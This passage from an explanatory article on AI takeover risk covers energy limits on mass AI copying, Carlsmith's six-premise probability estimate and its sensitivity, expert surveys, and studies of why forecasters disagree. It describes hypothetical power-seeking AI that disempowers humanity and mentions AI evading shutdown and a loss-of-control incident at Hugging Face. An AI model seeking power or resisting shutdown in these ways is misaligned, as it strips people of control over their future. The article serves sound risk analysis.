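| Each new generation of AI takes a year or more | Delays the first human-level system, but not the copying | Slows the loss and gives people time to respond |
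| Chips and electricity are scarce | Limits the number of copies and makes them harder to hide | Keeps AI too expensive for many jobs |
| Robots cannot do most physical work | Forces the AI to rely on human helpers | Leaves people with bargaining power in physical jobs |

Energy is a serious obstacle to a takeover that relies on outnumbering people. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, each of Karnofsky's copies would draw about 71 watts on H100 chips running at full speed. All 317 million would need about 23 gigawatts, a third more than the combined capacity of the 93 large AI sites that the International Energy Agency tracks. If each copy drew 10 kilowatts instead, they would need about 86% of the world's electricity. A force of that size could not hide, and people would have to build most of its power supply. A few thousand copies could hide more easily, but they would have to win by skill or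 surprise rather than numbers.

For gradual disempowerment, energy mainly affects the price of AI labour. An AI worker drawing 10 kilowatts would use about a dollar's worth of electricity an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If chips cost ten times as much as the power they use, as they did for the H100, the total would be about $11 an hour, which is cheap compared with an engineer in a rich country but expensive compared with most workers in a poor one. Replacing the world's roughly 3 billion workers one for one would take about eight times the world's present electricity at 10 kilowatts each, but only 8% of it at 100 watts each. If chips and software kept improving at their recent combined rate of about 3.5-fold a year, and all the gain went into cheaper labour, AI would reach 100 watts per worker in less than four years.

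Time helps people in both cases, but a slow change is also easier to ignore. In the example where the economy grows by 10% a year, the share that people control falls by less than five percentage points in the first year, while they have more to spend.

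## How likely experts judge a takeover to be, and where they differ

No AI takeover has happened, so nobody can calculate the probability of one from past cases, and every published figure is somebody's judgement. The figures are most useful when they come with separate estimates for each step of the argument, because readers can then see which step a person doubts.

### Carlsmith's six premises

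The best-known estimate of this kind, now mainly of historical interest, comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, split the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability that assumes all the earlier premises are true. He did not assume an intelligence explosion.

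| Premise | Probability | A reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that plans, understands how power works, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | AI progress may be too slow |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | More specialised systems may do most jobs well enough |
| 3. Making such AI safe from unintended power-seeking is much harder than making an unsafe version that still looks attractive to use | 40% | Tests may reveal most problems before release |
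| 4. Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | People may act on earlier warnings |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | People may contain even very costly failures |
| 6. This destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | The AI may create a good future anyway |

The total is the product of the six:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

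Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5%, and he would have added a percentage point or two for cases that do not quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. He never put much weight on the exact number. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

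### What the counterarguments do to the total

Suppose limits of time and energy make it much harder for AI to go from doing expensive damage to disempowering everyone. If this cuts the probability of the fifth premise from 0.40 to 0.10, the overall probability falls to about 1.3%. But if the limits only delay the same events by ten years, the overall probability may hardly change. A delay lowers it only if it pushes events past 2070, which postpones the danger rather than removing it.

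The argument that machines have no urge to dominate mostly affects the third premise. The table shows the effect of halving that premise's figure, and of making some other changes. All the new values are illustrative.

| Change to Carlsmith's figures | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Premise 5 falls to 0.10 | 1.3% |
| Premise 3 falls to 0.20 | 2.6% |
| Premises 1 and 2 become certain | 9.9% |
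| Premises 1 and 2 become certain, and premise 5 falls to 0.10 | 2.5% |

The last two rows matter because companies now compete to sell AI agents that plan and act, so the first two premises look much more likely than they did in 2021. Treating them as certain nearly doubles the overall probability, even if nobody becomes more worried about the goals of AI.

The argument from gradual development is harder to apply, because Carlsmith already allowed for it. He expected people to see "a good number of warning shots" before any very damaging failure, which is one reason he gave the fourth premise only 65%. A sceptic who lowers that figure because people will get warnings may be counting the same point twice.

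### Whether multiplying many steps misleads

Multiplying the premises' probabilities understates the risk if people treat linked steps as independent, an error Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". For example, if AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage despite warnings, the usual safeguards have failed, so total failure is more likely than it seems today. If accounting for this raised the fourth premise to 0.85 and the fifth to 0.70, Carlsmith's total would be about 12%.

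Using many premises can also lower the result artificially. Someone who never assigns a premise more than 90% will give an argument with ten premises at most a 35% chance, and one with twenty at most 12%. Carlsmith describes his estimate as a lower bound, since AI could seize power even if some of his six premises are false. He also leaves out disasters that involve no power-seeking by AI, which could include gradual disempowerment.

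The reply is that a single overall guess can hide just as many steps, and that people tend to find detailed stories too believable. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people rated a Californian earthquake causing a deadly flood as more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America, although the second includes the first. Carlsmith had a similar doubt about his own argument, which felt to him like "a very specific way things could go". He thinks such visions are generally wrong. He also warned that the people he talked to most about AI were heavily selected for being worried about it.

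Both errors are real, but they bias the estimate in opposite directions, so neither side can simply adjust the 5% in its own favour. Carlsmith again got about 5% from a version with only three premises, but this is a weak check because he deliberately kept his figures consistent.

### What AI researchers say

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that AI Impacts used 19,874 email addresses to invite people who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

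Respondents to one survey question estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 2023 survey.

The doubling of the median makes the change look bigger than it was, since the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question in the latest survey, 51% of researchers answered 10% or more, so a slightly less worried group would have had a lower median.

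The low response rate would skew the results if worried researchers were more or less willing to reply than others. Selection can matter a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk gave a median answer between 40% and 60% to a similar question before the event. The AI Impacts sample is far broader, but it probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less. Everyone in it also answered well before the incidents of 2026.

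Researchers can give disaster a substantial probability and still worry more about other risks. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% of researchers saw AI-assisted false information as a cause for substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The AI Impacts respondents were also split on what speed of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years: 34% chose faster, 29% the current speed and 34% slower. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of leading systems. Opinion may have shifted since 2024, but comparing two different surveys cannot establish that.

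### Two groups that hardly moved

In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested whether a long discussion would bring experts closer together, as it should if they disagreed mainly because they had not heard each other's arguments. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, who read, debated and forecast together for eight weeks. The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

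The concerned group and the sceptics forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate contributed little to even these small changes. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

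Each group could summarise the other's arguments, so misunderstanding does not explain the result well. They differed partly because the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

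The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and could change their minds. One of the best they found was whether METR would conclude that AI had certain autonomous abilities, including the ability to evade shutdown outside a controlled environment. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

The groups were much closer when asked the broader question of how likely AI is to cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics' median estimate was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of their disagreement about this century was therefore about how soon and how completely things could go wrong. The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it is weak evidence of how common either view is.

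### Extinction, loss of control and takeover

For the 20% and 0.12% estimates, FRI counted only extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left the world rich and its eight billion people healthy would not count.

Extinction could also happen without a takeover, for instance if a terrorist used AI to design a virus. Loss of control differs from both because it can be brief or local, as it was in the attack on Hugging Face. The published estimates mix these events and cover different time periods.

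| Estimate | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Power-seeking AI permanently disempowers humanity, with catastrophic results | 2070 | 5%, later over 10% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 survey | Extinction, or disempowerment that is similarly permanent and severe | None | Median 10% |
| FRI, 2023 study | Extinction or near-permanent collapse | 2100 | Medians 20% (concerned) and 0.12% (sceptics) |

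Carlsmith's figures come closest to measuring how likely a takeover is. The probability is 5.4% if we leave out his last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. We can't tell from the AI Impacts answers how much of the 10% is extinction. One reader of the FRI study commented that they thought extinction was about a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. If the typical researcher in the survey thought the same way, extinction would account for only about 2 of the 10 percentage points.

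People often lose these distinctions when they repeat the numbers. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that the median researcher saw "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", although the survey question also covered outcomes in which people survive without power. Paul Christiano warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", but Chivers (2026) is headlined *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

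Some insiders give estimates for extinction specifically. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of it within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In interviews published by Palisade Research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, said about half. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade calls its sample unrepresentative. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton thinks 10% within a decade is not unreasonable, but International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) also quotes him as saying that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

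The Forecasting Research Institute asked its own expert panel about an event that is easier to define: AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers from May and June, before the attack on Hugging Face. The median expert gave this event a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Panel members explained that fast progress leaves less time to adapt, which gives sceptics some support because it suggests that anything that slows AI would make people safer. The fivefold difference also reflects how capable AI becomes, since AI in the slow scenario is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work.

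### Causes and forecasts more than values

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (*Why They Disagree*, 2026) studied why people disagree about AI by using language models to analyse nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from 2018 to March 2026. The models picked out each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral.

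The models then compared optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from other guests and looked for the premises on which the two arguments first diverged. About 40% of these disagreements were about cause and effect, and 26% were about forecasts. Another 19% were about present or past facts, and 11% were about values. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

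Koçak and colleagues summarise the dispute as one between "emergence" and "design". The pessimists expect AI to develop abilities and goals that its makers did not foresee, while the optimists see it as a product its makers can shape. The optimists argued in six chains of reasoning that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it, and in ten that there is no believable path to superintelligence in the near future. The second argument has become harder to defend as AI has improved, and many of the interviews are several years old.

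The split of 87 to 106 can't be read as a poll, because the host chose the guests, one guest could contribute several conclusions, and people may give reasons in an interview that differ from their private ones. The use of language models adds further uncertainty. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted chains of reasoning without reservation, but that check did not cover the later step, which used the models to determine where two arguments diverged.

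The finding about values is more trustworthy than the exact percentages because FRI's participants, who had weeks to explain themselves, also disagreed mainly about what AI would do. Koçak and colleagues hope that research can narrow disputes about causes and that time will settle the forecasts. FRI's result suggests this will be slow, since even the participants' best test before 2030 would leave about 95% of the gap between them.
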